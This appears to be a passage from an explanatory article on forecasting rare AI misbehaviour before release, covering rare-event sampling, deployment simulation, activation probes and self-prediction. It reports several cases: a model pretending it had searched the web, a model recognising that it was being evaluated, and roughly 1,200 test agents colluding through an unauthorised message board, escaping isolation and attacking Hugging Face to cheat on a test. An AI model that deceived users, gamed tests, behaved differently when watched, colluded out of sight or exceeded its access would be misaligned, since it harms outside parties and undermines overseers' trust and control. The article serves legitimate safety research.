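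Other methods sample more heavily where failure seems likely. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling, drawing replies from a second model. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original model, but repeatedly pauses to shift effort to the partial replies that seem most likely to end badly, judging by the model's activations.

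A simplified example shows how many runs this can save. Suppose one run in 1,000 reaches some warning stage, and one in 1,000 of those goes on to fail, so one run in a million fails. Ten million ordinary runs would produce about ten failures. But 10,000 runs would reach the warning stage about ten times, and continuing each of those ten runs 1,000 times from that stage would also produce about ten failures. That takes about 20,000 runs, counting each continuation as a run.

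The method saves nothing if the failure comes without warning, because it has no basis for choosing the openings that lead to failure. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, caution that existing methods can be biased, or can give an estimate of zero for the rarest events.

### Forecasts checked after release

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, published by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI in July 2026, compared misbehaviour rates forecast before a model's release with the rates observed afterwards. To make the forecasts, the researchers took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed the last reply, and had the new model write that reply instead. Another model then graded the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or deceiving the user about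 a tool. After release, the researchers checked the forecasts by grading real conversations in the same way. The study covered four releases and about 1.3 million conversations.

For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts got the direction of the change right 84% of the time. On the subset of these kinds covered by OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, the forecasts were right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for predictions based on those prompts. Most forecast rates were within a factor of two to five of the real ones. But for GPT-5.4, assuming that the rates would stay the same as the previous model's did about as well overall, because many of them hardly changed.

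Williams and colleagues' largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 concerned its habit of using the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. With a perfect simulation, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They could run the right model on suitable conversations and still get a badly wrong forecast because they lacked an exact copy of the model's environment.

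Agents make this harder, because a single task can involve hundreds of calls to outside tools. The researchers can't let an unreleased model act on live systems, since it could cause the damage they are trying to forecast. Instead, they had another model simulate the tools' replies. When this model had access to the original conversation, the relevant code, past replies from the same tools and read-only network services, a third model could hardly tell the simulated runs from real ones. However, the original conversation is less helpful if the new agent acts very differently from the original one.

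The method's advantage over ordinary tests is that it looks like normal use. If a model is more careful when it recognises a test, a million clean tests may reveal little about what it does elsewhere. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to sort its own earlier runs into tests and real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of the runs from every group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. In 1.2% of runs in one group of safety tests and 26.8% in another, it wrote in its reasoning, unprompted, that someone was evaluating it, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. The rates for simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real ones.

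Simulated conversations can still miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations has about a 90% chance of missing it, but over a billion conversations it would happen about 100 times.

Outside auditors have no access to OpenAI's records, so the researchers repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose modestly, from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, but nobody has shown that public conversations would work as well for agents.

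### What earlier runs had shown at OpenAI

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) says that about 1,200 agents had worked together through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. They were trying to get the answers to the test they were taking. In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the security researcher Alan Woodward rejects the idea that the agent had gone rogue and says it did what it was asked to do, by cheating.

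There were some warning signs in earlier runs. According to an OpenAI technical report, agents were already using Artifactory, an internal server for software packages, to message one another in May. In early July, agents compromised the same server and caused an outage. The attack on Hugging Face came next and used a separate, previously unknown flaw in Artifactory. Jackson and Ford write that an OpenAI team noticed message-board activity in late May and that the company missed several chances to act.

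Neither of the earlier episodes was an attack on another company, so a forecast based on counting such attacks would have been zero, with an upper limit of 3/N, until the day one happened. The earlier runs did contain a milder version of the same behaviour, in which agents misused a shared server to get ahead, but people would have had to recognise it as a warning, much as Jones and colleagues learn from prompts that nearly succeed. No test of a single agent would have shown what 1,200 of them could do with a message board, because each agent's messages became part of the others' environment.

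The nonprofit METR evaluates AI systems, and an investigation such as its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) can reconstruct what happened in the recorded runs. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards in its public products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. Those safeguards monitor a run as it happens, so they don't depend on anyone having seen the same behaviour in a test.

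### Branches that merge or never happen

An overseer doesn't need to make all 10^15 runs if most of the differences between them have no consequences. Suppose an agent has to visit 50 offices in order and can reach each one by either of two corridors. There are about 10^15 routes, but if the choice of corridor affects nothing later, an overseer can check both corridors to each office with only 100 short runs. Hashlife saves work in a similar way, by calculating each repeated square only once.

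This shortcut can't be exact for language models. A model's output depends on all of the text so far, so two runs with different wording are never in exactly the same state, even if both agents are in the same office. The wording usually makes no difference, but sometimes it does, as with the bracket in the mathematics problem.

Deciding which differences to ignore also takes judgement. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that agents tend to use the same tools in the same order while varying the details they give to each tool. If that's right, an overseer could describe most runs with a short list of tool sequences. But that list wouldn't distinguish a run that deletes a temporary file from one that deletes a customer database if both used the same tool at the same step.

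Training removes many branches. *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that had to put a spray bottle in a cabinet in a simulated household. After one kind of training, seven of eight runs used the same six actions. After another kind, designed to encourage variety, the agent also succeeded every time but took more varied routes. Developers can therefore make an agent more repeatable.

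An agent can fail in the same way on every run, but that kind of failure is easy to discover. Rare branches are harder to rule out, because eight matching runs, or even 8,000, can't show that training has removed a branch with a one-in-a-million chance. Yang and colleagues also found that unexpected news can widen the agent's choices again.

### Forecasts by another model, or by the model itself

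If a small program could predict what a model will do, an overseer could use it instead of running the model thousands of times. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) lists probes that read a model's answer early and others that predict whether the model will refuse a request or state a falsehood.

*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) tests whether a model's activations can predict if it will answer correctly before it writes anything. When the 20-billion-weight version of GPT-OSS reasoned at length, a simple probe of its activations scored 0.64 on one task, and a slightly more complicated probe scored 0.76. Each score is the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect probe would score 1.

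Predicting the exact text is much harder. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports on probes used to predict later tokens of ordinary text in three models. The probes did no better than a list of the most common tokens when predicting eight tokens ahead.

Another approach is to ask the model what it would do. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compares models' predictions about their own behaviour with what they actually do, and with forecasts made by running them on similar scenarios. In some tests, the model saw the exact situation and had to estimate how likely it was to take a certain action. According to the paper's subtitle, what language models say about themselves "is generic". If so, a model's description of itself is a poor substitute for running it, although this could change as models improve.

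*Context–Answer Metamodels* (2026) describes a more promising predictor, a separate program that uses the main model's activations on a prompt to forecast its activations while answering. Other probes then check the forecast for signs of particular behaviours. The researchers trained the predictor on 500,000 ordinary prompts and a smaller set chosen to bring out odd behaviour, then tested it on 532 held-out prompts from the smaller set. For every group of behaviours, at least one version of the forecast did better than predicting the behaviour directly from the prompt's activations.

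The researchers sampled four replies to each test prompt. The predictor gave all four the same probability of showing a behaviour, because its only input is the prompt. It can therefore help an overseer choose which prompts to run more often. If it predicts a 25% chance of a harmful reply, the overseer still has to generate the replies to find out which are harmful.
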